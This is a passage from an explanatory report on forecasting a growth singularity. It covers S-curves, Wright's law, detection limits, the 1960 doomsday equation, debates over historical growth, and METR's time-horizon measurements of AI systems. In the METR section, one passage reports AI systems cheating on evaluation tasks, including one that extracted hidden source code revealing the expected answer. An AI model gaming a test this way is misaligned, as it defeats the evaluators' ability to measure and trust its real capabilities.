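The ceiling is even harder to estimate for some other S-curves. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and only then does damping begin. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect readings would not reveal the ceiling, although later readings would. Early readings cannot rule out such a curve. A forecaster who assumes a logistic shape still gets a definite ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues call this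 "spurious certainty" because it comes from her choice of formula.

For example, enthusiasts buy a new product first and cautious customers buy it much later. If the two groups behave differently, early sales figures can't be used to estimate the number of cautious customers, which determines the sales ceiling.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to study how much of a curve a forecaster needs. By its rule of thumb, if the readings cover at least half of the curve's range and each is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. That accuracy is useful, but a logistic curve's growth starts to slow halfway up its range, so the rule applies only once the slowdown has begun. It also assumes that the curve is logistic.

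People who fit an S-curve before its midpoint get uncertain answers, and they tend to place the midpoint close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve at each stage. Until the outbreak reached its midpoint, the fitted midpoint kept moving later as the forecast date did. Real forecasts have gone wrong in a similar way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters later predicted an imminent peak many times while production kept rising, though not all of them used fitted S-curves. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, and a little over a year later the count was at least ten times that.

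An S-curve that starts to flatten next year is no stronger evidence against a singularity than a hyperbola that goes to infinity next year is for one, because in both cases the forecaster is estimating a part of the curve she has not yet observed.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Sometimes another decade of data would not show which of two rival curves is right, because the conditions in which they differ have not occurred. The best-documented case in the study of technology involves two laws about falling costs. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total amount ever made. If Moore's law is true, costs fall on schedule whatever producers do, whereas under Wright's law they fall because producers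 gain experience.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on the cost and production records of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, in which the analyst fits a law to the earlier part of a record and lets it predict the later part. Wright's law gave the best predictions, but Moore's law did almost as well. The reason was that production itself had tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production X grows at a rate p, then X = X₀e^(pt), and Wright's law with exponent w becomes

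C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−w) = C₀e^(−wpt)

When production grows at a steady rate p, Wright's law gives the same result as Moore's law, with cost falling at the rate wp, where w measures how strongly cost falls with cumulative production. If production grows at 20 percent a year and w is 0.5, both laws have cost falling at 10 percent a year, and they will agree for as long as production grows at that pace.

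The two laws predict different costs when production growth changes. If annual output stopped growing today and stayed flat for ten years, cumulative production would triple. Cost would fall to 58 percent of its present level under Wright's law and to 37 percent under Moore's law. One such interruption would be more useful for distinguishing the laws than many more years of steady growth.

A close fit to one law is therefore weak evidence against the other. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell by about 0.34 percent for every 1 percent increase in the total payload ever launched. Wright's law accounted for 79 percent of the variation in cost over the whole record, and 95 percent since the turn of the century. If payloads had grown at a steady rate since then, a simple time trend would have fitted just as well.

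Singularity forecasts have the same ambiguity. Kurzweil extrapolates progress as a function of time. Another forecaster could hold that progress depends on the computing power and labour that companies put into research, which have also grown rapidly. As long as those inputs keep growing steadily, the two will make the same prediction. If investment stalled, the second forecaster's date would become later, but Kurzweil's would not change.

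### How soon could an ideal observer tell?

Suppose that measurement error disappeared and the observer could watch every single improvement as it happened. Li and co-authors, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how soon she could then distinguish acceleration from steady growth. In their model, progress comes in separate improvements, each of which multiplies the level A by 1 + h. The wait for the next improvement is random, but improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε. Each improvement therefore makes the next ones arrive faster, and raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

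ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

With ε = 0.39, each 1 percent improvement speeds up arrivals by about 0.4 percent. The observer has to detect this speedup despite the randomness of the waiting times.

Li and co-authors make the task as easy as they can. The observer knows the initial arrival rate. She also knows that either arrivals are steady or they have been accelerating from the start by a known ℓ. After n improvements she makes one decision, and she wants at most a 5 percent chance of error whichever possibility is true. For small ℓ, the number of improvements she needs is approximately

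n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

They call this the cube-root law, and it follows from how evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has shifted by kℓ, and the evidence in a single waiting time grows with the square of that shift. Over n waiting times, the total evidence is proportional to ℓ²n³. Since the observer needs a fixed amount of evidence, n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ². If ℓ is eight times smaller, she needs four times as many improvements.

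Their worked values use ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Times are in months, and the last column gives the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| Each improvement raises the level | Improvements needed | Expected time to decision | Expected time left | Range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 | 9.36–10.82 |
| by 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 | 4.40–6.88 |
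| twofold | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 |

If each improvement raises the level by 1 percent, the observer can decide when about 60 percent of the expected time to the blow-up remains and the level has grown less than fourfold. If each improvement doubles the level, she needs only nine improvements, but by then the level has grown 512-fold and less than two months remain on average. Large improvements are rare, so they give her few waiting times to compare. Whether an intelligence explosion would be visible in advance therefore depends heavily on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. Li and co-authors point out that their h has no direct empirical counterpart.

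Weaker feedback takes longer to detect but also leaves more time before the singularity. With ε = 0.1 and improvements of 1 percent, the cube-root law puts detection at about 320 improvements, which take about 18 months, with 47 months still to go. The ideal observer in this model has no measurement error, starts with the correct growth rate, and knows which alternative to look for, so this result looks far better than the earlier worked example, where a year of monthly readings could not separate ε = 0.1 from zero.

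If she also has to estimate the initial arrival rate, the authors expect her to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. If she does not know ℓ and wants to detect any acceleration at all, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because some feedback will always be too weak to detect with that number. With more improvements she can rule out weaker feedback, but she can never show that growth is exactly exponential, so someone who believes in a blow-up can always propose a smaller ε and a later date.

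The result also applies only to a single decision, made at a time fixed in advance. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement will raise false alarms more than 5 percent of the time. An acceleration that starts midway through the record is a separate problem that the paper leaves open.

Real observers have to infer improvements from papers, experiments and product releases, and judge which of them count. Li and co-authors illustrate this with 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all produced by one of its internal AI models. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The 722 manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results, so counting manuscripts instead of families could nearly double an observer's count of new ideas.

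The model has other simplifications: improvements are independent of each other and never make things worse, ε stays constant, and computing power and data never run short. According to the paper, its numbers illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts of AI development, so the table's figures of ten months and two months are not predictions.

### Why the date stays uncertain as it approaches

Even an observer who knew ε exactly could not predict the date precisely, because she would not know how long each future improvement would take. As the blow-up approaches, this uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same as a share of the remaining time.

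Suppose that each improvement doubles the level and ε is 0.39. When the expected wait for the next doubling is 4.5 months, the expected time to the blow-up is 19 months, with a 90 percent range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once the expected wait has fallen to one month, the expected time to the blow-up is 4.2 months, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. The upper end of the range is still more than three times the lower end.

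The reason is that each improvement shortens all future waits by the same factor, so what remains is a faster copy of the whole process. Larger improvements make the range wider. If each improvement raises the level by 1 percent, the random variations in the waits largely cancel out, and the initial range is 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each raises it tenfold, the initial range is 6.9 to 57 months.

This randomness adds to the uncertainty about ε. More data about the past can reduce that uncertainty, but not the randomness of future waits. Published estimates of the feedback are still wide enough to include values with no blow-up.

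In such a model, the current speed of progress is a better basis for planning than a calendar date. Li and co-authors consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the blow-up. With ε = 0.39 and improvements that double the level, preparation would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the example that begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, that point has already passed, even though the expected date of the blow-up is still 19 months away.

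## What dates do rival models draw from the long historical record?

A longer record makes a slight bend in a growth curve easier to detect, and the records of world population and output go back thousands of years. Several forecasters have fitted hyperbolas to these records and found blow-up dates in the twenty-first century. One forecast named a specific day in November 2026, which has now passed.

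### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes more crowded. This gives a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate. Instead of only competing for food, people form coalitions and develop technology together, so a larger population might grow faster. The authors let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N:

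(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the growth equation introduced earlier, with ε = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

where K is a constant and t* is the blow-up date, which they called doomsday.

They collected 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958, discarding any that seemed to copy another, and left the 1958 figure out of the fit. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. With this k, the feedback exponent ε is 1.01, so the growth rate roughly doubles whenever the population doubles.

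The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the stated error runs from 2021 to 2032, so the fit is too imprecise to identify a particular day. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a news story from the journal *Science*, which says von Foerster looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calling the choice a joke.

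Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the year more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. But that 4 percent refers to the span of time, not to population growth. On their curve, population doubled fewer than five times between AD 0 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

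They also ran the equation backwards, and it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers in their day thought the universe was about 24 billion years old, so the equation had to fail in the distant past as well as near the blow-up.

### What did the authors mean by the date?

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would reach infinity in 66 years. He was using the equation to draw attention to a more modest claim, that a population growing at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble. Many people at the time feared famine. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed, and that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

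The forecast was conditional, and the paper ends by proposing a way to prevent the condition from holding. A control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" would keep the population steady, as a thermostat does a temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

Their tone still misled people. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a history based on von Foerster's archived papers, MacEachern (2026) reports that he had trained as a magician and kept up the deadpan act in his replies to critics. The act eventually confused him too. He wrote a withering answer to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned the letter was a joke.

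### Thirty good years

Demographers objected immediately. One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. That rules out an infinite population, but it is a weak objection to the earlier part of the curve, because the equation's doubling time does not fall below nine months until 2025. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls that the public health expert Harold Dorn expected the forecast to prove unreliable in record time. He was wrong, because the equation did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population began to fall behind it only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

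The table compares the equation with rounded United Nations estimates. Populations are in billions, at the middle of the year that ends each period.

| Period | Population, equation | Population, actual | Growth per year, equation | Growth per year, actual | Blow-up date recalculated from actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2015 |
| 1970–1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2029 |
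| 1980–1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2041 |
| 1990–2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2064 |
| 2000–2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% | 2083 |
| 2010–2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 2101 |

The real population matches the equation's well until 1990, but the growth rates had already separated in the 1980s. The population grew faster in the 1960s than the equation implied, which put it about 12 percent ahead by 1970, and that lead hid the later slowdown for years. Part of the equation's long success therefore came from two errors that cancelled out. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was right about the number of people, but by then the growth rate was well below what the equation required.

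The last column gives the singularity date found by applying the formula t* = 1/(εg), with ε = 1, to the actual growth in each period and counting from the middle of that period. A forecaster who relied on recent growth would have predicted 2015 at first and 2101 five decades later. The date depends heavily on the last observation included, and after the 1960s each new decade moved it further into the future.

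The forecast had failed well before its deadline. Even if doomsday came in 2032, the latest date in the stated range, the equation would put the population at about 33 billion in November 2026. Gibbs gives the real figure as a little over 8 billion. The original curve reaches 8 billion 23 years before doomsday, when growth should be more than 4 percent a year, but actual growth is about 1 percent.

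Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of his equation, but his policy proposal did allow for it. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so people have done roughly what the paper recommended, without the "peoplo-stat" it proposed for controlling population. Strictly speaking, the forecast has not been refuted, because it was conditional and its condition did not hold.

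The theory behind it did worse. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed that populations whose members communicate grow faster as they get larger, with humanity as the test case. After 1960 the human population became far larger and communication far easier, but growth slowed. A defender of the theory would need to add a rule for when cooperation reduces births, and then test it elsewhere.

The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted on Slashdot, sees the failure as a warning against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". The last data points in the 1960 fit came from such a period. Medicine, sanitation and better food production had reduced death rates in many countries, but birth rates had not yet fallen.

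### A later doomsday from the same record

The historical estimates are also compatible with dates other than 2026. *End of the world in 2026?*, an article with an interactive version of the equation, invites readers to try a doomsday in 2100 with k = 1.17, which makes ε about 0.85, and calls the result a reasonably nice fit. That judgement is by eye, without error statistics, but with a well-chosen constant K, the curve for 2100 stays within about 18 percent of the 1960 curve from AD 0 to 1958.

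An 18 percent difference is more than twice the scatter of the original estimates, so a date of 2100 fits poorly if those estimates were as accurate as they looked. A date of 2040 is harder to dismiss, because with k = 1.04 a curve that becomes infinite that year stays within about 3 percent of the 1960 curve over the whole record. It would have predicted a population of about 12 billion in 2020, which is much too high but less than half the original prediction.

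The year 2040 lies outside the stated error of 5.5 years. However, a least-squares error is reliable only if the mistakes in the data are independent. If several historians relied on the same wrong guess about the Roman Empire or China, their figures would agree closely, and the 7 percent scatter would not reflect their shared error.

### Why would more people mean faster growth?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. His data reached from one million BC to 1990, and his argument can be reduced to two steps. For most of history the level of technology A limited how many people the land could feed, so that population was proportional to technology:

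N = bA

More people also meant more inventors, so technology improved at a rate proportional to population:

(1/A) dA/dt = cN

Because N is a fixed multiple of A, both have the same percentage growth rate. Population's percentage growth rate is therefore cN, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. Von Foerster and colleagues had found almost exactly this exponent without a theory of invention.

Each step of Kremer's loop can fail. The first, from output to population, stopped working during the twentieth century, when people with better technology and higher incomes began to have fewer children. Critics of the second step point out that a few places, such as ancient Greece, Song China and industrial England, produced a large share of all inventions, while much larger populations elsewhere produced few.

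World output shows a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the world economy's percentage growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* plots how long the world economy took to double at different times. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

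People who agree that past growth was hyperbolic can still disagree about what follows. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner fitted N = 200 billion/(2025 − t), which becomes infinite a year before von Foerster's date. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa instead built a model in which growth departs from the hyperbola before the curve becomes infinite. He placed the turning point around 2005 and expected the slowdown afterwards to mirror the earlier acceleration.

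### Hanson's growth modes

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described an economy with two speeds of growth rather than using a hyperbola. In the slow mode, growth depends on people's patience, because they invest only if the return is high enough to make them postpone consumption. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's wealth limits investment. From trends since 10,000 BC, he estimated that the switch to the fast mode might come around 2150, about a century and a half after he wrote.

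In 2000 Hanson described economic history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* summarises the figures, which rest on educated guesses by economic historians. The world economy doubled about every 900 years after the invention of farming, and has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War. Another 60-fold increase in speed would give a doubling time of three months. Hanson suggested days or weeks, and expected very large changes within a century.

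A new growth mode can begin long before anyone notices it. Suppose a farming economy doubles every 900 years, and an industrial sector, at first 1 percent of output, doubles every 15. Total output then grows by about 0.12 percent a year. A century later, industry makes up half of the economy and total growth has reached 2.3 percent. After another century, industry makes up nearly all of the economy and growth levels off at 4.6 percent.

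Halfway through this transition, a forecaster who measured the growth rate and how fast it was rising would calculate a feedback exponent of 0.94 and, using the formula t* = 1/(εg), predict a blow-up in 46 years. But the example has no feedback. Both sectors grow at constant rates, and total growth accelerates only because the faster sector makes up a rising share of the total.

The hyperbola and the sequence of modes give different forecasts because they explain acceleration differently. On a hyperbola, acceleration never stops because the rising level itself drives it. In Hanson's account, the growth rate rises only while one way of producing things replaces another, then stays constant until the next replacement. The current mode contains little information about when that will happen, so Hanson has to infer the timing from the few past transitions.

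A long enough sequence of growth modes can still converge on a date. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and is 60 times faster than the last. The present mode would take 150 years, the next two and a half years and the one after that about 15 days. All later modes together would last only hours. The economist David Roodman used this point to defend hyperbolic models, since Hanson's reasoning, carried far enough, also leads to a singularity. Hanson did not carry it that far, and one 60-fold jump is weak evidence for an endless series of them.

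### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman's own model, published in 2020, adds randomness to hyperbolic growth. World output y grows at a rate proportional to y^ε, plus random shocks at every moment. The shocks have lasting effects because later growth depends on the level of output. Using output since 10,000 BC, he estimates ε at about 0.55. If shocks leave output 20 percent higher than it would have been, the underlying growth rate is then about 11 percent higher, which raises output further. Shocks that lower output also reduce the underlying growth rate.

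The model therefore gives a range of possible histories, each with its own blow-up date. It also gives later dates than von Foerster's exponent would for the same current growth. If output grows at 3 percent a year, a hyperbola without shocks blows up in 33 years with ε = 1 and in 61 years with ε = 0.55. At 2 percent growth, the times are 50 and 91 years.

Adding randomness to the model allowed Roodman to test how well the curve fits the data. Many authors fit a formula to history and treat every difference between the formula and the data as noise. Roodman objects that any curve, even the skyline of Manhattan, would then fit, because any mismatch can be called noise. The assumption about noise has to be specific enough that data could contradict it. If the differences stay on one side of the curve for decades, for example, they are not independent, and the curve probably has the wrong shape.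 World population was above the doomsday curve for about thirty years and has been below it ever since.

When Roodman fitted his model only to output up to 1700, it put the chance of output as high as the actual 1820 level at about one in ten. This mild failure occurred at the Industrial Revolution, where Hanson would expect one. Roodman concluded that growth may well accelerate in episodes. But he knew of no simple equations that would produce such episodes, and he still gives some weight to the hyperbola.

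He also notes that the expected value of future output in his model is infinite, because even a small chance of a blow-up before the year in question is multiplied by infinity. He takes this as a reason not to dismiss extreme outcomes. But the reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, because the infinity comes from the part of the equation that almost nobody believes literally.

| Model | Data | Curve | Date |
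|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | World population, AD 0 to 1958 | Hyperbola, ε = 1.01 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Von Hoerner (1975) | World population | Hyperbola, ε = 1 | 2025 |
| Kremer (1993) | World population, one million BC to 1990 | Hyperbola, ε = 1, until birth rates fall | Early twenty-first century, had the trend continued |
| Kapitsa | World population | Hyperbola that bends into a slowdown | Turning point around 2005, no blow-up |
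| Hanson (1998) | World economy since 10,000 BC | Switch from a slow mode to a fast one | About 2150 |
| Hanson (2000) | World economy | Sequence of exponentials | New mode likely within a century |
| Roodman (2020) | World output since 10,000 BC | Hyperbola with random shocks, ε = 0.55 | A range of dates |

### How much do a few ancient figures matter?

All of these models need estimates of how fast populations and economies grew before anyone measured them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, examined the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published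 decades earlier.

Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution but argues that this may have happened only once. If growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years and then rose to a new level over a few centuries, a hyperbola will fit the whole record fairly well, because it passes through the low early figures and the high late ones. The fit would then depend mostly on one transition, which is not enough to estimate how often transitions occur.

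Garfinkel therefore ran a regression on only the population data up to 1700. He estimated a feedback exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with no blow-up at all. The range excludes Kremer's 1 and falls just short of Roodman's 0.55. At a current growth rate of 3 percent, its upper end would put a blow-up 67 years away. However, Garfinkel did not put much weight on this result, because he thought the data were too poor to confirm or refute hyperbolic growth.

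Figures for ancient output are not independent evidence either. Nobody measured the world's income in 5000 BC. If a historian assumes that people then lived close to subsistence and multiplies that income by an estimate of the population, the output series is just the population series in different units, and any acceleration in one will appear in the other. Some population estimates are also partly circular. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that authors had made up much of the historical data, often with a model of population growth already in mind.

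Christiano also agreed that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too poor to use. Growth then looks faster than in the preceding ten thousand years, but that depends on the population estimate for AD 1, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the records imply that the population doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the doubling time is 1,500 years. But if the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, it grew by only a third, and the doubling time is 3,600 years. Christiano thought that doubling times before AD 1 might have averaged something like 2,000 years, so growth after AD 1 could have either sped up or slowed down.

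But he did not accept Garfinkel's conclusion. One of his arguments uses only rough totals. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased 13,000-fold before AD 1. Nobody believes it did, so growth must have sped up at some point. He admitted that the argument also relies on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase before AD 1, which is much easier to believe.

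Christiano also argued for favoring the simpler hypothesis when the evidence is unclear. Three exponentials joined together have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola with noise, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Yet they fit badly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising. If the ancient figures are worthless, he said, we should discard them and keep the hyperbola.

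Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would also produce a gradual rise after 1500. He added that the period began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which supported a surge in population across the Old World. As a possible mechanism, he cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to build labour-saving machines. Allen's explanation does not depend on a law linking growth to world population.

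Christiano was not convinced that such stories favour a single jump. Garfinkel had listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, finance and organised research. If these changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually, and if they all changed together, the shared timing needs an explanation.

Archaeology might eventually settle part of this dispute. Researchers can estimate ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and several of these estimates show regional bursts of growth when intensive farming began. Garfinkel considered them the best evidence available, and at least weak evidence against a smooth hyperbola. Christiano distrusted them because people who take up farming also change what they build and throw away, so the number of surviving remains can rise faster than the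 population. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the data are almost useless for this question.

The slow growth of recent decades is better documented than anything in the ancient record, and it is a problem for both models. Christiano accepted that it is unlikely under a model of continuous acceleration. It is less surprising if growth comes in modes that each have a constant rate, though in his view Hanson's version of that model does not predict it well either.

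Garfinkel and Christiano argue at length, but their practical conclusions are not far apart. Garfinkel thinks there is less reason to expect an explosion than people had supposed. Christiano concludes from history only that one is possible, and says "maybe, maybe not" about whether it will come soon. He thinks even that is an important correction for people who assume the future must resemble the past fifty years. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. None of them presents the historical curve as a reliable way to predict the year of an explosion.

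### Lists of milestones

Some researchers use turning points instead of population or output. They list events such as the first cells, language, farming and computers, and measure the time between consecutive events. If the intervals shrink by a constant factor, the sequence has a blow-up date, as a hyperbola does.

Kurzweil compiled one such list and the physicist Alexander Panov another. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to Kurzweil's list and got a date of 2029. Unlike Kurzweil, Korotayev sees no reason to expect that technology will then accelerate by many orders of magnitude. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection, after which the pace of change slows over the long term. Theodore Modis fitted his own 28 milestones with a logistic curve, which never goes to infinity.

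Unlike population figures, a list of this kind has the weakness that its author decides what counts. People know more about recent events and tend to find them more important. If someone picks one milestone from about a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, each interval is a tenth as long as the one before, and the series converges on the present. A scholar who chose milestones the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

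The predicted date is especially sensitive to the last milestone on the list. Suppose an invented list ends with milestones in 1855, 1945 and 1990. The last two intervals are 90 and 45 years, and if the intervals keep halving, the predicted singularity comes in 2035. Adding one more milestone and recalculating the ratio from the latest two intervals changes the date to 2026 if the milestone chosen is from 2010, or to 2101 if it is from 2022.

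## Can measurements of AI systems tell the curves apart?

Tests of AI systems partly avoid the hindsight that affects lists of milestones, because testers choose the tasks before they know how the next system will do. Forecasters most often use the series of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses each system's ability as a length of time, which has risen from about a second for systems in 2019 to roughly a working week for those in late 2026.

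### From passed tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The horizon is not how long the system can work alone, and AI systems usually finish much sooner than people do.

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a financial program run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, takes about eight hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would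 take.

Each AI system then tries each task, typically eight times, and passes or fails. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β = 1, a system with a four-hour horizon would pass 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon would be one hour.

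The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each system's release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In its original 2025 paper, METR found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At those rates, h doubles every 3.6 and 7.6 months, respectively.

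The exponential trend does not depend on the formula for p. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee explained that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend in horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers the difficulty of tasks from AI systems' results on several benchmarks, converts difficulty into human time, and also finds an exponential trend, with the horizon doubling about every six months. So an exponential describes the past fairly well, though its doubling time depends on the period and the tests.

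### How precise are the readings?

The table gives some of METR's recent measurements. tdo (2025) collected the figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published them.

| System | Date | Task suite | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Original | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min |
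| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | At least 16 h |

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that interval covers 15 months of progress. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals for earlier readings typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. With errors of that size, the earlier worked example would need more than 4,000 readings instead of 350. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the systems take the same tests and share some of the errors.

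The intervals are wide because few tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, so passing one or two more could noticeably change a model's horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concludes that the series shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods, which makes a recent bend hard to detect.

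METR's results for Opus 4.6 show how much a measurement near the top of the scale depends on the analyst's choices. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of long research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and which Anthropic said it had not trained on. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell to nine hours even though the model's record had improved. This happened because Opus 4.6 sometimes fails easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallower curve, which drops to 50 percent success at a longer task length.

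Errors that grow with the horizon can create a bend in the trend, while random errors blur one. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. The correction cut recent values by up to 20 percent. Errors in how long tasks take humans could cause a similar distortion. Most of the longest tasks have only an estimated time, and those that look longest probably include many overestimates. METR roughly calculated that correcting for this might lower the latest horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent cut. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could lead people to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

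METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need many tasks that it fails. Some systems also cheat, which complicates scoring. METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

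The 16-hour limit applies to that suite, and METR has since added longer tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays press coverage of the update, reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

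### Four curves through the same results

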